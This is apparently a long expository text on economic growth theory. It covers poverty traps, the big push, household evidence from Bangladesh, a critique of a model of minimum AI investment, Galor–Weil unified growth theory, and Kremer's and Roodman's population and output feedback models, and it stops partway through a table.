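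The mechanism is an even poorer explanation of the takeoff around 1800. In Hansen and Prescott's model, capital earns 10 percent of farm income, so even with an elasticity of 2, TFP would have had to rise a hundredfold. Farms also needed land, which Solow explicitly leaves out. If land is included, capital would have to replace both land and labour easily. The mechanism is more interesting as a description of a future economy in which machines replace workers more easily than they do now.

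Some objections apply even if the elasticity is high. Pitchford doubted that businesses would keep investing as the return on capital fell, and noted that a very poor society may have nothing left to save after feeding itself.

Growth also depends on who saves. In the Solow model, people save a fixed fraction of all income, including income from capital. In a model with overlapping generations, such as Hansen and Prescott's, the young buy the capital stock from the old using only their wages. Jones and Manuelli's *Finite lifetimes and growth* shows that long-run growth must then be zero if the economy has one sector and no increasing returns. In the example above, wages grow only half as fast as capital per worker, so the young eventually can't afford the capital stock. A government can restore growth by redistributing income to the young, even if it taxes income to do so.

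Besides the condition on the elasticity, growth from capital alone therefore requires that a large part of capital's income goes back into investment, whether through its owners, inheritance or taxation.

### Two stable equilibria with a threshold between them

The amount of capital at the start doesn't affect the long-run outcome in the CES economy, but it decides the outcome in a poverty trap. In *Poverty Traps*, a review of the evidence, Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues define a trap as a situation with at least two stable equilibria, the lower of which means absolute poverty. By that definition Malthusian stagnation is not a trap, because Malthus's model has only one equilibrium. A gift of capital to a Malthusian economy leads to more people and no lasting gain in income, whereas a large enough gift to an economy in a trap makes it permanently richer.

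A small change to the opening Solow example produces a trap. In that example, with TFP (A) at 1, capital per worker settled at 8 and output per worker at 2. Now suppose that TFP doubles once capital per worker passes 15, perhaps because the country can then support a railway network or a class of trained engineers. Above 15, capital per worker settles at 22.6 and output per worker at 5.7.

An economy that starts with capital per worker of 14 saves too little to replace what wears out and slides back to 8, while one that starts at 16 climbs to 22.6. Because the economy is stable at 8, the effects of small windfalls fade. To escape, it needs an extra 7 units of capital per worker, equal to three and a half years' output, more or less at once, but it needs no further help after that.

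In this example, TFP jumps at the threshold. If TFP instead rose smoothly but steeply, the threshold would be an unstable equilibrium. An economy exactly at the threshold would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would send it up or down.

Costas Azariadis and Allan Drazen gave theories of this type their best-known form in 1990. They called the mechanism a threshold externality. An externality is an effect on others that people ignore when making their own decisions. In their work, for example, the return to learning can rise sharply once average knowledge passes a critical point, a benefit that no single student has reason to consider.

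A trap can also arise without any jump in productivity. Solow described one in which population falls at very low incomes, grows as people get richer, and grows more slowly once they are rich. If population at middling incomes grows faster than saving can equip the new workers, an economy that gains a little capital falls back into poverty, while "a major burst of investment" starts self-sustaining growth. Richard Nelson published a similar theory in 1956 and called it the low-level equilibrium trap, a name still in use.

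### The big push

A country might also remain poor because nobody wants to industrialize first. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed this in 1943, and Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned it into a formal model in 1989. In both versions, a modern factory needs many customers to cover its large fixed costs, but people in a poor country can't afford much and will only earn more once other factories employ them.

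In a simplified version with made-up numbers, an economy has many goods and 100 workers for each good, and people spend equally on all the goods. A workshop worker makes one unit, which sells for 1, and earns a wage of 1. A factory needs 20 workers just to keep it running, and each additional worker makes two units. The factory has to pay each worker 1.5 to attract them, and it can't charge more than the workshops do.

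If only one industry builds a factory, it can sell 100 units, because everyone else is still poor. It needs 50 workers to make them and 20 to run the factory, so it pays 105 in wages and loses 5. If every industry builds one, each employs all 100 of its workers, 80 of whom make 160 units. The 150 in wages and 10 in profits are just enough to buy the 160 units, so the factories together create the demand that makes each one profitable.

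This economy can escape if its businesses invest at the same time, even without new discoveries or donated capital. That is why the argument appealed to governments that wanted to plan industrialization.

The argument is weaker for countries that trade. If the lone factory could sell abroad at a price of 1, it could employ 100 workers, sell 160 units and make the profit of 10 without rich customers at home. Bandiera and colleagues therefore consider such traps less likely in small open economies. They add that a trap can persist despite trade if factories depend on specialised inputs they can't import, such as skilled labour.

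### Crossing by drift

The trap in the numerical example lasts forever only if A stays at 1 while the economy is below the threshold. As A rises, the lower equilibrium moves up. When A reaches 1.52, that equilibrium reaches 15 units of capital per worker and disappears, and the economy crosses the threshold without a push. This takes about 32 years if A grows 1.3 percent a year, and about 465 years at the 0.09 percent that Hansen and Prescott set for farming before 1800.

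Whether an economy needs a push thus depends largely on how fast conditions change below the threshold. A 32-year trap is a delay, but a 465-year trap would look permanent to anybody living in it, and a push can shorten it by several centuries.

Theories that require an outside push have trouble explaining the first industrial revolution, because nobody gave eighteenth-century Britain several years' output or coordinated its manufacturers. Something inside the economy must have moved it across the threshold, such as drift, a run of good luck or a change in expectations. Traps are more plausible as explanations of why other countries stayed behind, but Parente and Prescott's barriers could also explain the delay, and they require only one equilibrium.

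### Evidence from poor households

Most of the recent evidence on poverty traps comes from households, and the best of it comes from an experiment in rural Bangladesh. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,000 very poor households for 11 years. In 2007, the development organisation BRAC gave about half of them, chosen at random, productive assets worth around 9,045 taka (490 dollars, adjusted for local prices). Nearly all the women who received them chose a cow.

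Households that had more than 9,309 taka of assets after the transfer went on to accumulate more, while those with less tended to lose what they had. On average, the transfer left a family that started with nothing just short of this threshold. A cow was not enough if the family couldn't also afford, say, a cart to take the milk to market. The gap between the two groups was wider after 11 years than after four.

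BRAC's lottery determined who got a cow, but not how much a family owned beforehand, so families above the threshold may have been more capable. Balboni and colleagues checked this in the villages that received nothing at first, where families with slightly more assets were more likely to lose them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if small differences in wealth reflected ability. They also estimate that 98 percent of the households lived on wage labour at the start, though only 2 percent would have done best to specialise in it if they could have borrowed.

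Bandiera and colleagues report similar results from elsewhere:

- Ed Jee (2025) combined 27 randomized trials of cash and asset transfers, with nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries. He found that 59 percent of the households were below the threshold for their area, but only 25 percent were in a trap. Others could save their way out or would have stayed poor at any level of wealth.
- A 17-year record of 55 herding households in Ethiopia points to a threshold of 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd with which a family can move to better pasture. A later study of the same herders found the trap only among those of above-median ability.

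Other studies looked for traps and found none. Raj Arunachalam and Ajay Shenoy tested for one using data on 7,500 rural Indian households over about 30 years. If there is a single equilibrium, the richer a household is in one survey, the more likely its income is to fall by the next, since part of its wealth was luck. If there is a trap, that likelihood should drop suddenly at the threshold, because families just above it are getting richer. Arunachalam and Shenoy found no such drop. They did find that upper-caste households converged to about three times the wealth of disadvantaged castes, which suggests that discrimination kept people poor whatever they started with. Felix Naschold found no sign of several equilibria in Pakistan or in a different set of Ethiopian data.

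The evidence is also against the idea that hunger traps people in poverty. Such a trap requires 1 percent more income to improve nutrition enough to raise earnings by more than 1 percent. Estimates from cash-transfer experiments put the effect of 1 percent more income on food at 0.03 to 0.78 percent. Even at the top of that range, 1 percent more food would have to raise earnings by about 1.3 percent, which is unlikely for anyone not close to starvation.

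Kraay and McKenzie (2014) concluded in *Do poverty traps exist?* that traps are rare and mostly confined to remote or otherwise disadvantaged places. Since then, findings by Balboni and colleagues and an analysis by Jee have strengthened the case for traps, but mainly for simple rural economies where a single expensive asset separates the poor from the rest.

Household traps are real in some places, but they lend little support to the claim that national takeoffs need a push. A Bangladeshi family gets stuck because it can't borrow the price of a cow, which would let it join an occupation that already exists in the village. A country can borrow, trade and build up capital gradually. No experiment has randomly assigned large transfers to countries, and Kraay and McKenzie judged from the direct evidence that incomes as stagnant as trap models predict are "quite rare".

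### A minimum investment in AI

*AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) applies the idea of a trap to AI. In its model, AI pays off only after a firm has spent a minimum amount on things like data systems, legal compliance and reorganization. The paper builds on a 1996 model by Stephen Redding in which firms invest in research only if workers are skilled, and workers acquire skills only if they expect firms to invest.

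Each generation of workers and entrepreneurs lives for two periods. The young decide what fraction of the first period to spend on education, which makes them more productive in the second. Entrepreneurs decide what fraction i of first-period output to spend on AI. If i is below the minimum m, they gain nothing. Above it, their technology improves by a factor of

1 + η(i − m)

where η measures how effective the spending is. The next generation inherits the improved technology for free.

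Workers share in the output, so they study more if they expect better technology. Entrepreneurs gain more from investing in AI if their workers are well educated, and they also give up less, because young people who are studying produce less output to invest. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects AI, workers study, firms invest and the economy grows, but if nobody expects it, technology does not improve.

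Suzusho doesn't put numbers on the model, but it is easy to try some. Suppose the minimum is 13 percent of output, firms can invest at most 23 percent, and η is 2, so that investing the maximum improves technology by 20 percent. With plausible-looking values for the rest (education exponent 0.5, education productivity 0.8, discount rate 25 percent per period), workers who expect AI spend 15 percent of their youth studying, against 10 percent for those who don't. Let 100 be what a young worker would produce in the first period without studying:

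| Workers expect | Entrepreneur's discounted gain, before sharing with workers | Cost | Firms invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20.9 | 19.6 | yes |
| no AI | 20.1 | 20.6 | no |

With these settings, both outcomes are possible, and expectations decide between them, only if the most that firms can invest is between about 22.1 and 23.5 percent of output. Below that range nobody invests, and above it everybody does, whatever workers expect. The range would be wide only if education responded much more strongly to expectations.

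The paper's formal condition for the high-growth equilibrium is also flawed, because it depends on whether investing exactly the minimum, m, is profitable. It never is, since at i = m the firm pays the full cost and its technology doesn't improve. In the example, when workers expect AI, investment is worthwhile only at about 22 percent of output or more, far above the minimum of 13 percent. Two equilibria can still exist, but the real threshold is higher than m and depends on how much workers study. The claim that growth is zero in the low equilibrium doesn't follow either, unless education there exactly offsets the skills that each generation fails to pass on.

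Suzusho cites Japan as a country with low barriers but slow growth, and the United States and China as countries that overcame high barriers. These cases can't test the model, because nobody has measured the minimum investment, and other unmeasured parameters can explain any outcome. One of his sources fits poorly with a high barrier. In a McKinsey survey from early 2024, 65 percent of respondents said their organizations regularly used generative AI, almost twice the share ten months earlier. Using AI somewhere in a business is much easier than reorganizing the business around it, so reorganizing may still require a minimum investment. But firms that start small can learn from the systems they already run and use the proceeds to pay for the next step. They would then cross the threshold through gradual accumulation, without a push.

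## The view that population, technology and education feed one another

In the poverty-trap example with the railway, the economy escaped once rising TFP had removed its lower equilibrium, but the example didn't explain why TFP was rising. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Oded Galor and David Weil explain the rise through population. In their model, more people invent more, faster technological change makes education worthwhile, and educated people invent still more. Galor (2004), in *From Stagnation to Growth*, uses the name unified growth theory for models meant to cover income, technology and population over the whole of human history.

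### Three regimes

Galor and Weil divide that history into three regimes. The Malthusian regime is the stagnation described earlier. In the post-Malthusian regime, income per head rises, and people still have more children as they get richer. In the modern growth regime, income rises faster and richer people have fewer children.

Europe's total output grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent between 1700 and 1820. Population growth accounted for two thirds of the increase in both periods, so income per head grew by only 0.1 and then 0.2 percent a year. In the United Kingdom after 1700, output grew by 1.1 percent a year and population by 0.7 percent. Fertility in England and Wales didn't peak until 1871. It then fell quickly, from 154 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

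The theory therefore has to explain both why technological progress accelerated in the eighteenth century and why fertility fell about a hundred years later.

### What parents choose

Output in the model comes from land and skilled labour:

Y = H^μ · (A·T)^(1−μ)

H is the number of workers multiplied by their average human capital h, meaning skill and knowledge. Each adult has one unit of time to divide between work and children. Raising a child takes a fraction τ of that time, or τ + e if the parent also spends a fraction e educating the child. Parents care about their own consumption and the total income their children will earn, but they must first consume a subsistence minimum.

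Let z be what an adult would earn by working all the time, measured so that the minimum is 1. A poor parent works just long enough to reach the minimum and spends the remaining time, 1 − 1/z, on children. Once z exceeds 1/(1−γ), the parent spends a constant fraction γ on them. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, put numbers on the model, with τ at 0.15 and γ at 0.225:

| Potential income z | Total time for children | Time per child | Children per adult |
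|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 1.29 or more | 0.225 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1.29 or more | 0.225 | 0.225 | 1.0 |

Population is stable at one child per adult. The first three rows show the Malthusian response to higher income. In the last row the parents are no poorer, but they educate their children, so they can raise fewer.

Income has no effect on whether parents educate. They have a given amount of time for children, so they pick the e that yields the most human capital per unit of that time, h/(τ + e). The answer depends on g, the growth of technology from one generation to the next. New technology makes some of what people know obsolete, and educated people lose less. Lagerlöf writes this as

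h = (e + b) / (e + b + g)

where b, about 0.13, stands for what children learn just from being looked after. In the time it takes to raise two children with the education in the table's last row, a parent could raise three without any. If technology grows by 50 percent a generation, the three have about 7 percent more human capital between them. If it grows by 236 percent, the two have slightly more. Parents educate only if g exceeds a critical rate, which is 96 percent a generation with these numbers.

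The idea comes from Theodore Schultz, who argued in 1964 that farmers can learn everything from their parents if methods never change, but that the ability to judge something new becomes valuable when methods do change. Galor and Weil cite a study of India's green revolution by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, which found that new crops raised both the return to schooling and school enrolment.

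Taken literally, the assumption also implies that if technological progress stopped, parents would eventually stop educating their children, however advanced the technology. One could instead assume that education pays more when the level of technology is higher. Galor and Weil acknowledge that this would produce many of the same results, but the takeoff would not depend on population, since technology would eventually reach the necessary level even if the number of people never changed. They reject this alternative because it amounts to assuming that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history. The claim that population triggers the takeoff therefore depends on how one models the return to education.

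### How the stagnant equilibrium disappears

Technology improves faster when there are more people and when they are better educated, though it still improves slowly if nobody is educated. Education and progress therefore determine each other, and Galor and Weil draw the two relationships as curves, with education on the horizontal axis and progress on the vertical one. One curve shows the progress that results from each level of education, for a given population. The other shows the education that parents choose at each rate of progress. This second curve runs up the vertical axis until progress reaches the critical rate, and then bends to the right. The economy is in equilibrium where the curves cross.

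A made-up example gives the same picture. Suppose that population alone produces progress of p percent a generation and that each year of schooling adds 1.5 points:

g = p + 1.5e

Parents provide no schooling until progress exceeds 10 percent. Above that, they add one year for each additional percentage point, up to 8 years.

| Population | p | Schooling in equilibrium | Progress per generation |
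|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | none | 4 percent |
| Medium | 8 | none, or 8 years | 8 or 20 percent |
| Large | 11 | 8 years | 23 percent |

With a small population, the curves cross only at zero schooling. If a king forced every child through school, the next generation of parents would provide less schooling, and eventually parents would provide none. With a medium population, the curves cross three times. The crossings at zero and 8 years are stable, and the one at 4 years is unstable. This economy is in a trap like those in the previous section, and a burst of schooling that took it past 4 years would free it. Galor and Weil mention that a random shock could do this, but they don't pursue the idea, because an economy that starts without schooling stays there.

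Small improvements in technology keep population growing, and population growth raises the progress curve. At p = 10 the crossing at zero schooling is about to disappear, and at p = 11 it is gone. Parents then provide 1 year of schooling. Their better-educated children improve technology faster and provide 2.5 years, and the next two generations provide 4.75 and then 8. Progress rises from 11 to 23 percent a generation with no further contribution from population.

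No parameter changes at any point. Parents have the same preferences, raising a child takes the same amount of time, and the formula linking progress to population and schooling stays the same. Only the size of the population shifts the progress curve, and it grows so slowly that each generation seems to live in a permanent equilibrium. Technology also accumulates, but before the takeoff it matters only because it supports a larger population.

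### Why population growth rises before it falls

Faster progress raises income, so parents close to subsistence can afford more children, but it also makes education more worthwhile, so each child takes more time. At first the income effect is stronger, and population growth rises with progress. Once potential income has passed 1/(1−γ), further gains no longer increase the time that parents spend on children. Parents who give each child more education must then have fewer children, and population growth falls.

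Galor and Weil's explanation of the fall in fertility differs from most others. Economists have also attributed it to high income itself, to rising wages for women, which make time spent on children more expensive, and to a shift from children supporting their parents to parents supporting their children.

Galor and Weil say in a footnote that, strictly speaking, income per head in their model stays at subsistence throughout the post-Malthusian regime, whereas in Europe it rose. They attribute the mismatch to their assumption that parents educate children at home, since this teaching doesn't count as output. If parents paid schools instead, measured income would rise.

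The model also makes no firm prediction about long-run population. If population levels off, education and the rate of technological progress do too. If it keeps growing, progress keeps accelerating, and if it shrinks, progress slows.

### Comparison with a technology that becomes profitable

Hansen and Prescott use two production functions and take the growth of technology as given, whereas Galor and Weil use one and explain why technological progress speeds up. Population growth causes the takeoff in Galor and Weil's model. In Hansen and Prescott's, it only prevents a rise in the productivity that factories need to be worth using.

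Education still becomes profitable at some point, but the old equilibrium vanishes because the feedback after that point is strong. In the example, one more year of schooling in one generation leads to 1.5 more years in the next, so schooling keeps rising until it reaches the maximum. If each extra year led to only 0.5 more years in the next generation, schooling would settle at 2 years when p = 11 and at 4 years when p = 12. The economy would then leave stagnation gradually as population grew, without ever having had two equilibria.

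Lagerlöf's formulas produce this more gradual version. His baseline has a single equilibrium at each population level, and education rises smoothly from zero once population passes a threshold. He notes that small changes to the formulas could restore the multiple equilibria and would then probably make the transition much faster. Whether the takeoff is abrupt or gradual therefore depends on the shape of curves that nobody has measured for the eighteenth century.

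### The role of physical capital

Galor and Weil's model contains no physical capital, such as machines or buildings, and nobody owns the land. They say that adding physical capital would not change the results qualitatively, because it has no role in their mechanism.

Galor and Omer Moav gave it one in 2004, in a theory of how growth shifted from physical to human capital. The core of the argument fits into the production function for a modern economy, with H in place of L:

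Y = A · K^α · H^(1−α)

Write k for K/H, and suppose that machines last one generation. A parent who spends a little more on a child can leave the child a machine, which earns αA·k^(α−1), or pay for schooling. If the first unit spent on schooling adds v units of human capital, it earns v(1−α)A·k^α. Schooling is the better choice when

k > α / ((1−α)v)

TFP appears on both sides and cancels out. The threshold is a level of physical capital rather than population, and with α at one third and v at 0.1, it is k = 5. While capital is scarce, its return is so high that families who can save buy machines and nobody pays for schooling. As capital accumulates, its return falls and the wage for skill rises, until schooling becomes worthwhile.

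In Galor and Moav's model, the effect of inequality on growth changes as schooling replaces machines as the main source of growth. They assume that the rich save a larger fraction of their income, so inequality speeds up growth at first. Later it slows growth, because each person can absorb only so much schooling and poor families can't borrow to pay for it.

### What a simulation adds

Lagerlöf simulated the Galor–Weil model in generations of 20 years. He chose the parameters so that in the long run income per worker grows by 2.4 percent a year, parents spend 7.5 percent of their time on education and population is constant, so the simulation isn't evidence for any of those figures. He also started population at 5 percent of the threshold, which gives about 600 years of stagnation. A smaller initial population would have delayed the takeoff, so its date is the modeller's choice, as in the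 other models. He did not directly impose the path from stagnation to the long run. Along that path, population growth and technical progress rise together and then diverge, and income grows slowly for a long time after technology has begun to accelerate.

More surprisingly, the simulated population swings violently. At the initial equilibrium, adults earn 1.18 times what they need for subsistence and have one child each. Ten percent more people on the same land would cut income by less than 4 percent, but because most income goes on subsistence, the number of children per adult would fall to 0.78. The next generation would be 14 percent below equilibrium, and the one after that 15 percent above it. If a child takes less than about 13.5 percent of a parent's time, the population eventually dies out. The cycles disappear if a child takes 28 percent or more, which Lagerlöf thinks may be unrealistic.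 European population did fluctuate more before 1800 than since, but he doesn't claim that the Black Death was a cycle of this kind.

His equations also give an order of events that he doesn't discuss. The right-hand column below shows how fast output would grow with the same people, skills and land:

| Stage | Growth of technology per generation | Effect on output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the simulation | 5 percent | 0.09 percent |
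| Technology outpaces the fastest possible population growth | 50 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Parents begin to educate | 96 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Long run | 236 percent | 2.4 percent |

Population can grow by at most 50 percent a generation, since no adult has more than 1.5 children. Once technology grows faster than that, income per head rises even if nobody goes to school. With Lagerlöf's numbers, this happens when population is only about half the size at which education starts. If education were impossible, income per head would still take off, eventually growing by about 1 percent a year while population grew by 2 percent. Galor and Weil instead assume that education begins while population can still keep up with technology.

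### Tests of the Malthusian stage

Ashraf and Galor found in a cross-country test that earlier farming led to denser populations but not to detectably higher incomes. Land that was better for farming had the same effects. The results held when they allowed for latitude, access to waterways, distance from the most advanced societies and the share of land in the tropics, and when they used a direct index of the technologies in use in the years 1 and 1000.

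Some lasting difference between countries might still raise both technology and population density, so the study also compared changes over time. Places where technology had advanced more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE had larger increases in density over the following thousand years, while income per head hardly responded.

This is good evidence that the Malthusian stage existed, but we can't use it to determine how the stage ended. Ashraf and Galor point out that the same predictions follow from Hansen and Prescott's model and from Galor and Weil's, which share the Malthusian assumptions.

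The link from population to progress can't by itself explain why Britain industrialized before China, which had far more people. Galor and Weil offer the model as a description of Europe and its offshoots, and they allow for differences in culture and policy between countries. They also suggest that imported grain and emigration to the Americas helped Europe by relieving the pressure on land when income had begun to rise but fertility had not yet fallen. They don't apply the model to countries developing today, which can import technology whatever the size of their population.

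### Population thresholds for farming and for industry

Population can also act as a threshold even if it has no effect on invention. Suppose people can live by hunting, farming or industry, and that population grows when output per person is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Hunters have less food per head as their numbers rise, so without farming their population would stop growing when each hunter gets 1. They start to farm before that point if a farmer on unused land can produce 1.2, but never do if a farmer can produce only 0.9. Better hunting makes no difference, because it raises the number of hunters and the number needed to make farming attractive in the same proportion.

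Farmers eventually run out of land too. Suppose the land can support at most 10 million people. Industry yields 2 units per worker but has a fixed cost of 8 million units, which everybody shares. Ten million people would get 1.2 units each from industry, more than they would from farming, so the economy industrializes before its population reaches the limit. If the land can support only 7 million, each person would get less than 0.9 units from industry, and the economy stays agricultural. More productive farming can therefore lead to industrialization by feeding enough people to share the fixed cost.

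In this example the transition isn't inevitable, because methods never improve within a stage and population can stop short of the next one. If farming improved even slowly, the limit would rise from 7 million past 8 million, and industry would follow. The example also doesn't produce sustained growth. As population rises, income per head approaches 2 and stays there, and nothing makes fertility fall. In Galor and Weil's model, feedback between education and technology turns a higher level of income into lasting growth.

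### The dispute over schooling

Critics of the theory object that British industry took off when people had hardly any schooling. In England and Wales, people born between 1801 and 1805, when the industrial revolution was already well under way, spent an average of 2.3 years in school. The average rose to 5.2 years for those born in the early 1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Galor and Weil cite these figures to show that schooling rose as fertility fell, but they concede that parts of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled workers.

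Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800. To isolate the effect of the engines, they used the location of coal-bearing rock, since nearby coal made engines cheap to run. Counties with more engines developed a larger share of skilled workers but had lower literacy and school enrolment. Early machines apparently created work for mechanics who had learned on the job and drew children out of school.

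That agrees with the historian Joel Mokyr's explanation of the British lead. According to Galor, Mokyr emphasizes both a closer connection between science and practical technique and the skilled mechanics and instrument makers who could turn designs into working machines. A few thousand such people might have been enough, even if everyone else had little schooling.

Other evidence favours the theory. Raphaël Franck and Galor found that steam engines in France raised literacy and schooling. The engines they studied date from around 1840, though, so the two studies may both be right about their own periods. Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found that parents in Prussia in 1849 were choosing between more children and better-educated ones, as the model assumes, decades before the national birth rate fell.

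The best reply to the objection is that the theory needs schooling only to explain the later of its two events, the fall in fertility after 1870. Population growth can account for the earlier one, the acceleration of technology in the eighteenth century. Galor and Moav's theory predicts the delay, since families invest in machines before schooling. Galor goes further and argues that, for most of the development process, new technology mattered less than skills and falling fertility, because population growth absorbed most of the gains from earlier inventions.

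This reply works for the century after 1850, when schooling rose, fertility fell and growth in income per head sped up greatly. It works less well for the century before. British income per head was already growing by about 0.4 percent a year between 1700 and 1820, while population growth was speeding up and most children had little or no schooling. If education didn't start that growth, population alone has to account for it in the theory, as it does in Michael Kremer's model, which leaves out schooling.

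## The view that growth accelerated without a threshold, and the historical evidence

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes population the only cause of faster progress. In his model, the same equations hold from the Stone Age onward and growth accelerates from the start, but it only becomes fast enough to notice in the eighteenth century. If he is right, explaining the Industrial Revolution doesn't require a threshold.

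### Why each doubling takes half as long

An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of having one, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and TFP grows at a rate νL, where ν is a constant and L is the number of people. They live off the land:

Y = A · L^μ · T^(1−μ)

Income per head is A·(T/L)^(1−μ), and population growth holds it at subsistence. When A rises by 1 percent, population therefore has to rise by 1/(1−μ) percent, or 3 percent if land's exponent is a third. Population growth is then

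growth of L = νL/(1−μ) = cL

so it is proportional to population itself. This is the feedback formula from the first section with ε equal to 1.

Kremer's main estimate of c is 0.524 percent a year per billion people. A population of half a billion would grow by 0.26 percent a year, one billion by 0.52 percent and two billion by 1.05 percent. A doubling takes 1/(2cL) years, which is 191 years from half a billion, 95 from one billion and 48 from two. Starting from half a billion, the infinite series of doublings takes 382 years in total. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to population data and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke.

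Growth still accelerates if ideas get harder to find. If each person adds a fixed amount to A each year rather than a fixed percentage, the population growth rate is proportional to L^(2/3), and each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before. The feedback remains strong because a small gain in technology supports a large gain in population.

A model could also leave out population and make technology's growth depend only on the existing level of technology. To match the population figures, technology would then have to grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. Kremer points out that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such acceleration.

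Families can't have children at an unlimited rate, so the formula must eventually fail. In the fuller version of the model, population growth rises with income when incomes are low and falls with it when they are high. As L grows, income must rise slowly to keep population growing at the rate cL. At some point cL exceeds the fastest population growth that any level of income produces. Population then falls behind technology, income per head rises faster and fertility declines. Technology accelerates smoothly throughout, but income per head goes through something very like a threshold.

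### What the population figures show

Kremer tested the formula on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. Three other sets of estimates give values of c between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimated the exponent on population from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

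The fit looks different when one follows population from one doubling to the next. The dates below are interpolated between Kremer's figures, except the last, which is the United Nations' date for world population reaching eight billion.

| Doubling of world population | Dates | Years it took | Years by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 million | 3840–2830 BCE | 1,010 | 12,200 |
| 16 to 31 million | 2830–1760 BCE | 1,070 | 6,100 |
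| 31 to 63 million | 1760–840 BCE | 920 | 3,050 |
| 63 to 125 million | 840–340 BCE | 500 | 1,530 |
| 125 to 250 million | 340 BCE–940 CE | 1,270 | 760 |
| 250 to 500 million | 940–1565 | 630 | 380 |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 1565–1820 | 250 | 190 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 1820–1931 | 110 | 95 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 1931–1974 | 43 | 48 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 1974–2022 | 48 | 24 |

The formula fits the data well from about 1565 to 1974. Before that, each doubling took between 500 and 1,270 years, with no clear trend, whereas the formula implies that doubling times fell from 12,200 years to 380.

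These early misses barely affect the regression because it measures errors in percentage points of growth. Around 4000 BCE, the formula gives growth of 0.004 percent a year, while the actual figure is 0.07 percent, about 19 times as much. But the error is only 0.07 percentage points, which is small compared with the 2 percent growth of the 1960s.

Kremer anticipated the objection that his result depends on the last two centuries. He reports that population growth averaged 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. However, the first average combines five millennia of almost no growth with five of much faster growth. Between 5000 BCE and the year 1, population grew by 0.071 percent a year, almost the same rate as in the next 1,600 years, when the world had on average about seven times as many people.

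He also finds that population is a significant predictor of growth in samples that end at any date after 4000 BCE, if long periods are given more weight than short ones. But these samples all start a million years ago, when the population of hunters took some 200,000 years to double, so a single jump in growth at the adoption of farming would also make population a significant predictor.

### Regions that lost contact

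Kremer's other test compares four regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If each region started with similar technology and the same number of people per acre, larger regions had more people, and therefore more inventors, and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
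|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500 the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the four larger regions (the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania) would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order on both.

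The theory predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. Matching the Old World's density in 1500 requires a value of c six times the regression estimate, and even then the formula gives the Americas only a sixth of their actual density. The four regions also differ in more than area. The Old World, for example, had more plants and animals suitable for domestication.

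The comparison is still decent evidence that population affects technology. It therefore counts against Hansen and Prescott's assumption that technology grows at a rate nobody influences, but not against Galor and Weil's threshold model, in which population also affects technology.

### Whether population was enough

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (2001), Charles Jones simulates a model from 25,000 BCE with the same feedback, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas allow more people. But he concludes that the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth was arguably a change in institutions that raised the share of output going to inventors.

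In the simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, the help that old ideas give in finding new ones for a factor of 4, and better pay for inventors for the remaining factor of 245. Jones doesn't explain why the pay improved, so much of the acceleration comes from outside the model. In Hansen and Prescott's terms, the improvement in pay is a change in the structure of the economy.

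This weakens any claim that population growth made an industrial revolution inevitable. In Kremer's formula, cutting the number of ideas per person by a factor of 245 makes every doubling take 245 times as long. The 382 years that remained at half a billion people would become more than 90,000. Even if an acceleration is inevitable in principle, it can be too far off to explain what happened around 1800.

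### Roodman's fit and the year 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to gross world product, the total output of all countries, and made room for chance. In the notation used here, output grows at the rate

g = c·Y^ε − δ + random shocks

where δ stands for the decay of what people have built or learned. A shock has lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Earlier studies had fitted such curves without modelling how one period's bad luck carries over into the next.

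Using output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about two thirds as long as the last. The estimate is about half of what Kremer's formula assumes, but output eventually becomes infinite with any value above zero. Roodman then simulates many futures starting from output in 2019, and in half of them output becomes infinite by 2047.

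The standard error on that date is 8 years, which covers uncertainty about the parameters but not about the formula. In the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but this figure is meaningful only if the formula holds exactly.

Other choices of data give other dates:

| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
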